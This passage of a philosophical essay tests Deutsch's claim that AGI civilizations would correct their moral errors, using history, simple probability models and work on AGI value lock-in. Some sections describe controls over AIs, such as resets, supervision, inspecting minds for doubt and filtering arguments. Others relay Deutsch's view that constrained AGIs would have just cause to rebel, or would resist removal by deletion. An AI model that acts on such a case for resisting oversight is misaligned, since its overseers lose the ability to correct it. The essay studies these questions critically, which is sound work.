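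The history doesn't prove step 1 either. It suggests that people in static societies were about as able as we are, but that could be true even if nobody is universal. In an online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one participant argues that any limit on memory also limits which theories a person can entertain. Deutsch answers that people can add memory, if only with pencil and paper. A sceptic replies that the understanding then belongs to the person and the pencil together. Another exchange in the discussion is about the problem that if there were something humans couldn't think of, they could hardly give an example.

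However, the argument about moral errors doesn't need full universality. Some Greeks saw, with the memory they had, that slavery was unjust. Step 1 could therefore be narrowed to the claim that people can understand the kinds of moral errors they have made so far.

The history cannot test step 2, because nobody has observed a civilization of AGIs. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post that takes Deutsch's side, claims that a real AGI would be a person and a universal explainer, and that enlarging a language model will not produce one. If the first claim is right, human history, including its static societies, is evidence about AGIs.

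Step 3, that explanation can expose moral errors, has some support, since people did expose the errors in the usual defences of slavery. But we know only about the moral errors that somebody has exposed, so we can't tell from history whether there are others that explanation can't reach.

### Häggström's objection

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch draws a bolder conclusion from steps 1 and 2, that there can be no superhuman mind, only automation that lets the human kind of thinking run faster and with more working memory. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in a footnote to his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* that this theory does not rule out robots capable of exterminating us. Häggström (2022), in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, defended the footnote against an anonymous commenter on his blog. He said that if being a universal explainer protected people from an army of robots,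 it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen.

The commenter answered that this was not Deutsch's argument and that Häggström's quotation had cut out the part about speed and memory. That is a fair reply. Deutsch told Patel that he would never say humanity can't destroy itself, because universal minds are free to make wrong choices, including enough to be fatal.

The chess example is a better objection to step 4. Häggström could presumably understand any of Carlsen's moves given enough time, but he would still lose because the game would end first. A society likewise has to find its errors before something ends it, and the range of what its members can understand doesn't determine how long finding them takes.

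Greater speed would help, but perhaps less than it seems. The commenter also quotes a blog post's estimate that an AGI with a processor a thousand times as powerful as a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. Ancient Egypt had far more people than that and still kept slaves throughout its history.

Häggström's second argument concerns what minds do with moral knowledge. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had argued that a superintelligent machine could reason about ethics, and so would abandon a goal such as turning the world into paperclips. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that the machine could reason about ethics and might sometimes reflect on its goals. But it needs a standard to compare two goals, and the standard it already has is its present goal. If it considers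 preserving ecosystems instead, it will work out which choice leads to more paperclips, and in most situations it will keep making paperclips.

He says moral reasoning could change such a machine's conduct only if three disputed claims were all true. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and learning it must compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it.

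Human history is some evidence against the third claim. If Bernard Williams was right about the Greeks, many slave owners thought enslavement was an undeserved disaster and went on owning slaves. Perhaps they didn't fully know that slavery was wrong, but they knew enough to be uncomfortable, and their discomfort changed very little.

Deutsch would reject the paperclip machine as a model of an AGI, since he thinks a creative mind must be able to revise its values. Häggström thinks humans are unlike that machine because we are often unsure what our final goals are, or whether we have any, which makes it easy for our culture to change them. If so, static societies are even harder to square with step 4, because their members kept their moral errors even though no fixed goal forced them to.

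Revising one's goals also does not guarantee that they improve. Following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures a mind's goals as moving through a space of possible goals until they settle. If there is only one place to settle, all minds end up with the same goals, but if there are several, a mind's final goals depend on its initial ones. Step 4 requires that there be only one such place, or at least that all of them be morally acceptable.

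### Two readings of step 4

Step 4 is the claim that universal explainers will, in time, expose and correct whatever errors they can expose. If "in time" means within some stated period, the step is false for any period shorter than 160 generations, because legal slavery is known to have lasted that long, and some techniques stayed the same for even longer.

Even in a dynamic society, able people can overlook an idea for decades. Deutsch told Patel that if theoretical physics had not begun to solidify in the 1920s, people would have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and built them in the 1960s. He published his own founding paper on the subject in 1985. Whether or not he is right about the cause, he evidently thinks some of the cleverest people alive could miss an available idea for half a century.

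If "in time" means only "sooner or later", no finite stretch of history can refute the step. But a society that is able to correct an error won't necessarily do so, since it may perish first or get better at stifling doubt.

Step 5, that a civilization of AIs would correct its moral errors, therefore doesn't follow. It may still be true, and Deutsch's admirers have given several reasons to think that errors eventually get corrected.

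### "Humanity did escape"

The simplest reason to think that people in static societies could correct their errors is that people eventually did. After more than 7,000 generations, they found a way to keep criticizing and improving their ideas without having to redesign the human brain. Within a few centuries they had abolished legal slavery and begun to treat women as equals. They needed to succeed only once, because other societies could copy the method.

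This shows that escape is possible, but it is poor evidence that escape is likely, because only people in a changing society ask why societies used to change so slowly. If only ten of a thousand planets inhabited by universal explainers ever escaped stasis, historians on those ten would find an escape in their past. They would find the same thing if all thousand had escaped, so they can't tell from their own history whether escape is rare or common. Philosophers dispute whether the existence of somebody to ask is itself evidence that escapes are common, but few would want to base a forecast on it.

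We could learn more if more societies had escaped stasis independently, but very few seem to have done so. *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (Goldstone, 2002) argues that many earlier economies had bursts of real growth, with rising populations, better living standards and new techniques. Its examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and China under the Qing dynasty. None of these bursts turned into modern industrial growth, which required engines running on fossil fuels, a science based on experiment, and a large class of craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood some of the science. Goldstone thinks this combination arose only in Britain and was unlikely to have arisen anywhere else.

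*From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes the same pattern. Between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries, income per person in Britain and Sweden hardly grew in the long run, although people there had windmills, heavy ploughs and eventually the printing press. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, one of the winners, argues that craftsmen knew what worked and natural philosophers knew some of why it worked, but they seldom exchanged this knowledge, so one invention rarely led to the next.

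If Goldstone is right, industrial growth began independently only once and spread to other societies through contact. That single case is compatible with almost any probability of such growth starting. Economic growth also doesn't show that a society is correcting its moral errors. British ships carried more Africans into slavery in the century when British industry took off than in any earlier century.

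### Are static societies too fragile to last?

In *Ceilings and Horizons*, an essay on Deutsch's book, Zeshan argues that a static society is doomed whatever it does. If it blocks new ideas, it will sooner or later meet a problem it doesn't know how to solve. If it fails to block them, they will replace the old ones. Deutsch agrees that suppressing creativity leaves a society more vulnerable to the outside forces that will eventually destroy it. On this view, moral errors can't last forever, because the static societies that protect them eventually end.

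This is partly right, though Deutsch also grants that a long-lived static society is presumably stable, meaning it keeps its knowledge when small, unexpected problems arise. P2P Foundation's *Dynamic vs Static Societies* adds that stability was an achievement in a dangerous world, and that people without science to test new ideas were not foolish to distrust them.

The larger difficulty is that a society destroyed by its errors has not corrected them. A static society has to escape stasis before its errors destroy it, and a simple model shows how to think about which happens first.

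Suppose that each year a static society has a chance *e* of escaping and a chance *d* of being destroyed, and otherwise stays as it was. It escapes in the first year with probability *e*, in the second with probability (1 − *e* − *d*)*e*, and so on. Adding up all the years gives the chance that it escapes before anything destroys it:

*e* / (*e* + *d*).

Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that a static society's chance of escaping in a given year, *e*, is 1 in 10,000, and its chance of being destroyed, *d*, is 1 in 1,000. If nothing could destroy the society, it would eventually escape, after 10,000 years on average. With the risk of destruction, its chance of ever escaping is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A larger *d* would lower that chance. For the society to have at least an even chance, *d* could be no larger than *e*.

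If there are 20 such societies and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (10/11)²⁰, or 15 per cent, so the chance that at least one escapes is 85 per cent. A single unified civilization still has only a 9 per cent chance of escaping. To match the 20 societies, it would have to cut its yearly risk of destruction from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 57,000.

The model also shows how the selection effect can mislead. With these numbers, the race lasts 909 years on average, whether it ends in escape or destruction. A historian in a society that escaped after about 909 years might conclude that the yearly chance of escape was 1 in 909, which is eleven times the true chance. The length of the wait depends on *e* + *d*, so the historian can't tell from it which of the two was larger.

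Real societies differ from this model in several ways, some of which favour Zeshan. When a human society fell, others usually took over its land and people. If a new static society replaces each one that falls, the race restarts, and one will eventually escape as long as the replacements keep coming. That may be roughly what happened. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. At the higher rate, the chance of lasting so long would be less than one in a million. So fragile societies came and went within a species that was fairly safe, which left time for many trials. A civilization with no outsiders to replace it would not have this advantage.

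Other differences count against Zeshan. Twenty societies that trade, intermarry and copy one another's customs are not independent, and if they all make the same mistakes, they may amount to far fewer than 20 trials. Deutsch's theory also implies that *e* falls as customs suppress doubt more effectively. If *e* starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every thousand years, the single society's chance drops from 9 per cent to about 6 per cent.

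The risk of destruction may fall with age too. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, discusses the idea that the longer something that doesn't wear out has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. This may apply to institutions and perhaps to civilizations. If so, an old static society has more time to escape, but also more time to go on being wrong. If *e* and *d* fall in the same proportion, the odds of escaping stay the same and the wait gets longer. Likewise, if everything in a society of fast thinkers happens a thousand times as quickly, including disasters, its chance of escaping is still 9 per cent.

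A society that escapes stasis can still be destroyed. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but before physicists understood the atomic nucleus, it would have seemed absurd that someone could destroy a city by bringing two lumps of metal together.

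Deutsch thinks knowledge makes us safer on balance. He told Patel that a ten-kilometre asteroid would have wiped out humanity at almost any time in the past two million years, whereas now it would just mean higher taxes. He also rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of discovery to drawing balls from a jar that may contain a black one, an invention that destroys us. Deutsch says every harmless ball we draw reduces the number of black ones left, because it gives us new means of defence. He and Nielsen could both be right, with natural dangers shrinking while man-made ones grow. Dynamic societies have existed for too short a time to show which effect is larger.

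### "Only bad ideas stood in the way"

Zeshan also argues, without relying on collapse, that only the laws of physics and the limits people impose on themselves through their ideas can block the growth of knowledge. Static societies ran into the second kind of limit, which people can break. The ceiling on human knowledge is therefore temporary, unlike the ceiling on what genes can achieve by random mutation.

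Deutsch gives the best support for this. He points out that genes give people strong desires to eat, mate, avoid pain and stay alive, yet people regularly give up each of these for an idea. If people can unlearn drives that basic, he doubts that any inborn tendency could make the Enlightenment impossible. He also says that anti-rational memes are never entirely immutable.

The two-way division between laws of physics and self-imposed bad ideas leaves out many obstacles. A Stone Age band could lose a difficult craft because it had too few people to keep it up. A slave was held back by his owner's power, even if he had no illusions about slavery himself. The owner's bad ideas helped to keep that power in place, but the slave could not change them by thinking harder.

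Where ideas really were the obstacle, Deutsch's account is less comforting than Zeshan's. Deutsch calls it ironic that genes matter so little, while some learned behaviour is the real reason many human problems are so hard to solve. A custom may be harder to give up than an instinct. Our genes evolved mainly to control animals that could not question their instincts, whereas anti-rational memes evolved among people, and the surviving ones are those that best withstood their holders' attempts to reason their way out of them.

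So people can change bad ideas, but this only repeats step 1 and doesn't show that they will. The reply is useful in practice because if the obstacle is an idea, then teaching, argument and a change of upbringing can in principle remove it, and nobody needs to wait for evolution to produce a better brain.

### Inheriting the critical tradition

The strongest reply is compatible with everything so far. Escape may have been a fluke against terrible odds, but it has happened, and later minds don't have to repeat it. A child born in Stockholm today doesn't need to reinvent the practice of questioning teachers, and neither would an AGI that people raised within our culture. It could read Popper, the abolitionists and their opponents before it formed any customs of its own. Human prehistory would then be a bad guide to its future, much as navigation before the compass is a bad guide to sailing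 with one. Deutsch also argues that if a changing society can keep evolving for long enough, rational memes must eventually displace anti-rational ones.

This changes the question from how a society escapes stasis to how it avoids falling back into it. The later Greeks and the successors of Ibn al-Haytham both fell back, even though they had their predecessors' books.

Heirs also inherit the rest of the culture. Deutsch thinks most of the ideas that hold our society together are close variants of ideas that evolved under static conditions. His main example is marriage. He says few couples adapt its traditional terms to what they want, and many who divorce marry again on the same terms. A reader can reject his view of marriage and still accept that a mind that learns from human culture will learn some of its unexamined customs along with the habit of examining customs.

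The same kind of arithmetic applies to relapse. Imagine a society that nothing can destroy, which starts out dynamic, falls back into stasis with a yearly chance *r*, and escapes again with a yearly chance *e*. After *t* years, the chance that it is dynamic is about

*e*/(*e* + *r*) + [*r*/(*e* + *r*)] × exp(−(*e* + *r*)*t*).

The first term is the chance the society would eventually have reached without any inheritance, and the second is its head start. With invented values of 1 in 1,000 for *r* and 1 in 10,000 for *e*, the chance is 91 per cent after a century, 39 per cent after a thousand years and 9 per cent after five thousand. The inheritance raises the chance a great deal at first but hardly at all in the long run, unless the heirs keep *r* very low.

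Capitalism Magazine's *Why Most Civilizations Fail, Part 3* (2026), which defends Deutsch's theory, accepts that progress will continue only as long as societies keep up the institutions that allow criticism. It describes the West as still in a fragile transition. The Nobel Prize committee similarly notes that stagnation was the norm for most of history and warns that it could return if, for example, a few companies came to dominate their markets or governments restricted academic freedom. Mokyr's work suggests that one reason is that new inventions threaten people who profit from the old ones, and those people will block change if institutions let them.

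So minds that inherit the critical tradition have better prospects of correcting their errors than people had in the Stone Age. But the reply makes correction depend on maintaining that tradition, which is different from being intelligent.

### What delay costs

According to all four replies, correction comes eventually, but none specifies when. In science the delay often matters little, because a later physicist can use a discovery as well as an earlier physicist could have. But moral errors have victims, and a later correction does nothing for those who are already dead. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships to the Americas, most of them before Britain banned its slave trade in 1807.

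If an error harms *H* new people a year and has a constant yearly chance *c* of being corrected, the expected number of victims before correction is *H*/*c*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *H* is 1,000 and *c* is 1 in 10,000. The expected number of victims is then ten million, even though correction is certain in the long run if the society survives. In a larger civilization, the error would harm more people in the same time.

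Even a very late correction might do far more good than the error did harm, because the future may be very long and hold very many people. That is a good reason to care whether correction comes at all. The timing still matters, though, because an earlier correction would have helped everyone the later one helps, and others too.

### The argument that survives

To repair step 4, its defenders have to add the conditions that intelligence doesn't supply. The civilization has to survive. Its members have to be able to hear rival views of how they should live and argue about them openly. The people whom an error harms, or others willing to speak for them, need enough influence that those who profit from it can't simply ignore them. And once people have corrected an error, they have to pass the correction on. If these conditions hold well enough to keep the chance of correction from dwindling,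 a conclusion about the long run does follow:

1. Humans can expose at least some of their moral errors by explanation.
2. Any AGI would be able to expose those errors too.
3. Suppose that a civilization of AGIs survives, and that in every century, whatever happened before, there is at least a fixed chance *c*, greater than zero, that its members will expose a given error of this kind and correct it for good.
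4. Then the chance that the error lasts *n* centuries is at most (1 − *c*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.
5. So a civilization of AGIs that meets the conditions in step 3 will almost certainly correct the error eventually, though perhaps only after a very long time, and one that doesn't meet them may never correct it.

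## How a civilization of AIs could remain in error

Whether a civilization of AGIs would keep a steady chance of correcting its moral errors depends on what AGIs are like and on how people, or other AGIs, treat them.

Deutsch thinks an AGI would be a person, and *Beyond Reward and Punishment* contrasts such a mind with a chess engine. Since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved chess engines by narrowing the search further and further to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn chess too, but it could also refuse to play, prefer an interesting move to a winning one, or invent a different game. Deutsch says that building an AGI that couldn't help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child to be unable to choose a path in life.

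Deutsch therefore opposes putting limits on what an AGI can think. In a 2021 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for *Conversations with Tyler*, he imagined programmers who, fearing that a machine will make too many paperclips, install code that extinguishes any such thought. He calls this slavery, and expects it to make the machine much less creative, leave its remaining creativity as dangerous as before, and give it a just cause for rebellion. He would instead give AGIs full human rights and membership of our culture. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that nobody could punish a robot that can restore itself from a backup. Deutsch answers that a copy needs hardware to run on, so courts could fine AGIs, and that fear of punishment is mostly not why decent people keep their promises.

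In the same essay, Deutsch warns against trying to produce AGIs by letting simpler programs evolve in a virtual world. He says that if this succeeded it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because we don't know how to do it without causing vast suffering, or how to prevent "the evolution of a static culture". So his optimism covers AGIs that join a society with critical traditions, but not AGIs that develop a culture of their own. He also describes the adults of prehistoric societies as people who "had in effect been reduced to AIs", skilled at enacting their culture and unable to consider any other.

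### Language models and the unit distance conjecture

Deutsch doesn't think that language models are minds of this kind. He told Colwell in December 2025 that they are not the way to achieve AGI. On *Strange Loop*, a podcast by the software company Sana, he said that they help him write perhaps twice as fast but are developing in almost the opposite direction from AGI. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks human thought is mainly about choosing motivations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him whether he would be convinced by a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that he would.

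In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that mathematicians had worked on since Paul Erdős made it in 1946. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a plane. Erdős guessed that the largest possible count grows only barely faster than *n*, so that it eventually stays below any power of *n* above the first, even *n*^1.01. The model showed that some arrangements have too many pairs for this to be true.

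The disproof would not surprise the sociologist Harry Collins. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he argues that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, where the rules are fixed or the data are clean, including discoveries that people lack the speed or endurance to make. He thinks frontier science differs because scientists first have to agree on what counts as data and invent words for what they find. Mathematics suits machines unusually well, since anyone can check a proof line by line. But the disproof makes it hard to maintain that language models only rearrange what people have already written. It doesn't meet Deutsch's standard, because Erdős supplied the problem. Two months later, Deutsch led a discussion on the limitations of language models for the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme,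 so the result had apparently not changed his mind.

His distinction matters for moral errors even if he is wrong about language models. Machines could solve the problems they are given brilliantly and never question their aims, much as the Azande reasoned well within their beliefs. A civilization of such machines could be far ahead of us in mathematics and still keep whatever moral errors it started with.

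### Storing values exactly

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a society's values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to it. The paper calls a feature of the future locked in when many outcomes were possible beforehand and only a few remain likely afterwards. It says much less about whether anyone would want to lock in their values than about whether they could.

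Founders of states and religions have usually had to rely on writing to pass on their values, and writing records too little. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology invented after their deaths. An institution with AGI could instead store whole minds, either emulations of its founders' brains or AGIs that had discussed the founders' values with them in detail, and run them whenever it needed a ruling. If it kept copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

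But exact storage doesn't stop a mind from changing while it runs. An AI that manages a city for fifty years will learn things its designers never considered, and some of them may alter its values even if the hardware works perfectly. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several ways to prevent this. The institution could reset its AIs to an earlier, well-tested state as often as their work allowed. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them discuss it. AIs that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. The AIs could also inspect one another's internal workings for signs of doubt about the institution's principles.

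Voting deals with changes that happen at random. Suppose that each of three copies makes a wrong decision with probability *ε*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3*ε*²(1 − *ε*) + *ε*³.

If *ε*, the error rate of each copy, is 1 per cent, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 0.0298 per cent of the time, about 34 times less often than a single copy. With five copies, the majority is wrong only about once in 100,000 decisions. These figures hold only if the copies make mistakes independently. If a tenth of each copy's errors came from a flaw they all shared, three copies would vote wrongly about 0.12 per cent of the time, and adding more copies could not bring the figure below 0.1 per cent. This is why Finnveden and his co-authors want the voters to have slightly different backgrounds.

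Some arguments might change the AIs' values whenever the AIs encountered them. An institution that feared this could train simple programs to recognize those arguments and keep them away from everyone else. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy altogether, and technology too if new inventions kept raising questions that its values didn't answer. Values that would prove incoherent on reflection could then last indefinitely, because nobody would reflect on them. Finnveden and his co-authors hope that few institutions would choose this. They also accept that institutions that continued philosophy might all eventually arrive at similar values, in which case some values could be locked in only by halting philosophy.

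### When correction preserves the mistake

Engineers call these methods error correction, and Deutsch uses the same term for what critics do, but the aims are opposite. Engineers use these methods to keep copies identical to an original they assume is right, while critics look for errors that may be in the original itself. If a chart shows a rock in the wrong place, every perfect copy will show it there too.

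Voting illustrates how the first kind can obstruct the second. Suppose that three copies share a moral error, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance per century of recognizing it. They vote, and the institution resets any copy in the minority. The error is corrected only if at least two copies recognize it in the same century. The chance of that is about 0.03 per cent per century, so the average wait is about 340,000 years. With five copies, the average wait is about ten million years.

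Now suppose that a copy that sees the error can explain it to the others, and that they accept good arguments. Only one copy then needs to see the error for the society to correct it. The chance that at least one does so in a given century is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent, with three copies, and nearly 5 per cent with five. Adding copies therefore makes correction more likely if the society listens to dissenters, but less likely if it outvotes and resets them.

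Voting helps when most voters are more likely to be right than wrong, as Condorcet proved in 1785. Voters who have inherited a moral error are more likely to be wrong about it. The copies in *AGI and Lock-in* can also discuss hard cases before deciding, but they discuss what the original values require, so a copy that rejected those values would count as faulty.

Criticism also depends on accurate copying. Einstein could explain Mercury's orbit partly because astronomers had kept accurate records of how it differed from Newton's predictions. A society whose records decayed would lose its corrections along with its mistakes, as Stone Age societies often lost techniques. Exact copying becomes dangerous when a society uses it to protect its values from criticism as well as from accidental change.

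### AIs and static societies compared

| Feature | Static human society | Civilization of AIs | Effect on correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and new generations | Everyone dies, and children learn the customs afresh | AIs can run indefinitely or start as copies of older ones | Hinders |
| Copying of ideas | Learners have to guess at ideas and often change them | Can be exact | Preserves both errors and corrections |
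| Outside rivals | Neighbours invade, trade and set examples | None, if one institution governs everywhere | Hinders |
| Dissenters | Can hide their doubts, run away or refuse to work | Supervisors may detect doubts and reset the doubter | Hinders |
| Awareness of alternatives | Often slight, especially without writing | Complete, unless somebody filters the record | Helps |
| Speed and memory | Limited to what brains and simple tools allow | Can grow with the hardware | Helps |

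The importance of death is hard to judge. The economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. Yet *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, presumably because many lose power in other ways. In science, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that after eminent biologists died early, researchers who had never worked with them began publishing markedly more in their fields. So death probably removes some obstacles to criticism, even when nobody has refuted the people who die.

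Deutsch argues that static societies have to stifle criticism because children rebuild every custom in their own minds. An AI that starts as an exact copy of another has nothing to rebuild, so a civilization of AIs might stay the same for ages without frightening or coercing anyone. We therefore couldn't assume that such a civilization was free to change just because it was kind.

Deutsch doubts that AGIs would copy themselves much. On *Strange Loop*, he said that an AGI would own the computer it runs on and would have to buy or share hardware to make a clone, which would compete with it for the same job. He thinks people are valuable because they differ, so a billion copies of one mind would add little to what one could do. If he is right, a free civilization of AGIs would be varied and have plenty of possible critics. But this depends on AGIs having property and rights, because an institution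 that owned the computers could make as many copies as it liked.

Outsiders have often changed societies that tried to stay the same. Japan had almost entirely given up guns, but it soon rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan thinks that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were plainly richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders on Earth, and on the models that Finnveden and his co-authors cite, humans or their successors would probably not meet an alien civilization for billions of years.

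Dissenters would also lose much of their leverage. Slaves who ran away or broke tools put pressure on their owners because the owners needed their work. Rulers have needed soldiers who would obey them. If loyal AIs did all the essential work, a strike by the rest of the population would have little effect on those in power. A doubter among the loyal AIs might be in an even weaker position than a heretic in a static society. The heretic could keep quiet until he found a friend, but supervisors who could read an AI's thoughts could reset it before it said anything.

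AIs' greatest advantage would be the written record, which would expose them to far more alternatives to their beliefs than the Azande ever met. But a filter on dangerous arguments could keep those alternatives from them, much as Sparta shut out foreign ideas. Frequent resets would add another feature of what Horton called the closed predicament, since an AI that forgets each failure can't notice a pattern.

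Thinking faster helps with some kinds of moral inquiry more than others. Deutsch points out that a mathematician who thinks ten times as fast gets through ten times as much work, but an astronomer waiting three years for data from a satellite still waits three years. Working out what a principle implies is like mathematics, while finding out how people fare under a new rule is more like astronomy. Faster thinking in London could not have shortened the years it took to learn what freed slaves in Jamaica would do with their freedom.

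### Would a stagnant civilization survive?

Deutsch disagrees most sharply with *AGI and Lock-in* about how long such a civilization could last. Asked on *Strange Loop* where humanity will be in a few million years, he said it will have spread through the galaxy within a million years if it avoids becoming a static society, and will almost certainly be extinct if it doesn't. He thinks every creative society before the Enlightenment destroyed itself by impeding its own ability to solve problems. For the same reason, he is less afraid of an enslaved AGI, since the more narrowly somebody channels its creativity, the worse it will handle the unexpected.

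Finnveden and his co-authors think a stagnant civilization on Earth is the easiest kind to keep stable. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, a civilization would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. They expect AIs to have much better odds, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten humanity mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun and kills crops, and AIs could run on nuclear power.

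They also answer the point about impaired creativity. A company that impaired its AIs would lose to a company that didn't, but an institution with no rivals could use slow, closely supervised AIs that spent most of their effort checking one another, without being outcompeted.

Deutsch is right that nobody can list the problems of the next million years. But on his own account, people with creative minds lived in static societies for at least hundreds of thousands of years, and although most of those societies perished, there were always others. Static societies evidently don't perish quickly enough for their collapse to be a reliable remedy for stagnation. And if he is right that they eventually perish, a single static civilization of AIs would have no successor to try again.

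### What critical institutions would have to do

Popper thought political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to focus on who should rule, which they answered with the wise, the people, or the workers. Since any ruler may turn out to be bad or incompetent, he asked how to arrange institutions so that such rulers can't do too much damage. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he distinguished governments that people can remove without bloodshed, for example through an election, from those they can remove only by a successful revolution. Deutsch applies the same test to policies.

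A civilization of AIs would pass the test if somebody could replace the systems in power, and the values they act on, without having to defeat those systems. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an institution could be safe from revolution and still let its population change it by voting. The civilization would fail if the values it protected included no procedure for revising them. The founders' wisdom doesn't affect the result. Deutsch told Cowen that being able to correct errors in a political system is much more important than getting the system right at the start.

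Deutsch observes that we don't give Einstein extra votes, because election rules can't depend on knowing who is right. But if every copy of an AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could manufacture a majority. The rules would have to prevent this, perhaps by making copies share a single vote. They would also have to let an AGI be removed from office without being deleted. If AGIs are persons and deletion were the only way to remove them, removal would be violent and an AGI in office would have strong reason to resist.

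Voting alone wouldn't be enough. People used to object to democracy on the ground that 51 per cent of the voters would dispossess the other 49. Deutsch says that imposing voting without other institutions leads to exactly this, but that it doesn't happen where voting is part of a larger system of criticism. For AIs, that system would have to find errors as well as allow their removal. Its members would need access to arguments against the prevailing values and a record of failures that those responsible could not erase. The people, animals or AIs harmed by a policy would need a guaranteed way to be heard, since they might have no work to withhold in protest.

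Some of the methods for preventing change would also be useful for correcting errors. *AGI and Lock-in* lists warning signs of changing values, including disagreements that AIs with different experiences can't resolve and conclusions that less-informed copies of the same AI strongly reject. An institution that wanted to stay the same would treat these as faults to remove, but one open to criticism could investigate them. Before resetting an AI that had come to doubt its principles, it could keep a copy and ask other AIs to answer the doubts. This would work only if the other AIs differed enough to judge the doubts independently, which researchers can test.

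Such institutions may be difficult to set up from scratch. Deutsch uses "institution" to mean mainly the expectations that people share, which he thinks make up 90 per cent of the United States Supreme Court. He admires the political philosopher William Godwin (1756–1836), who wanted universal suffrage. As Deutsch recalls the story, Godwin was dismayed when revolutionaries in Portugal wrote it into a constitution overnight, because he thought the Portuguese weren't ready and the change should come gradually. Programmers could give a million AIs the same constitution in an afternoon, but the AIs' other learning would determine whether they also expected officials to answer criticism and objected when they didn't.

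### Protecting the means of correction

A society that could change everything about itself could also abolish its means of correcting errors. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The West German constitution of 1949 therefore forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.

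Finnveden and his co-authors make a similar case for some stability after AGI. They think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Part of their reasoning is that lock-in may be hard to avoid. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. The same arithmetic makes moral correction almost certain in the long run, so the outcome depends on which comes first. A society that wants to keep correcting its errors would have to keep the yearly chance of lock-in very low, which requires keeping something fixed.

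Early events can have lasting effects even if nobody tries to lock anything in. Suppose that two AIs disagree about a moral question, and that every new AI adopts the view of an existing one picked at random. (This model is called Pólya's urn.) If the first newcomer adopts view A, the expected share of AIs holding A is two-thirds, however many join later. The thousandth newcomer changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Before anyone joins, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, regardless of the quality of the two views. Real AIs would presumably weigh arguments too, but developers already train some models partly on the output of earlier ones, which could give early opinions a similar advantage.

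In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, one of the essays in *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that AGI is likely to make such lasting effects possible soon, because people will have more control over the future and fewer disruptions will upset their arrangements. He also describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a ruling group lasts long enough to develop the means of lasting longer, and then repeats the process. Such a group could last a million years without knowing at the start how to do so. Finnveden and his co-authors note that lock-in could happen gradually, with no definite moment at which anyone decides to fix society's values for good.

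MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to a particular vision of the ideal future, because we have almost no idea what the best future would be like. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a very good future. He suggests that in such a state the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. Popper wanted something similar from an open society, although MacAskill puts more emphasis on keeping many futures available until people have thought about them.

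Deciding what to protect is hard because the founders of a critical institution may write their own moral errors into the protected rules. One of MacAskill's suggestions for keeping options open is to make commitments explicitly temporary. The United States Constitution of 1787 did this with one of its worst provisions, which barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any earlier amendment of that clause. Congress passed a ban in 1807 that took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed. The Constitution set no such date for slavery itself, which lasted until the Civil War.

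## Experiments on criticism and conformity among AI systems

A civilization of AIs would need fewer institutions for criticism if capable AIs noticed and corrected one another's errors on their own. Researchers have begun to test whether they do by having groups of language models work, vote or argue together. Deutsch wouldn't count these models as universal explainers, but they can write programs and follow arguments, so their behaviour shows whether AIs with that much ability automatically criticize one another.

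### Teams in which nobody checks

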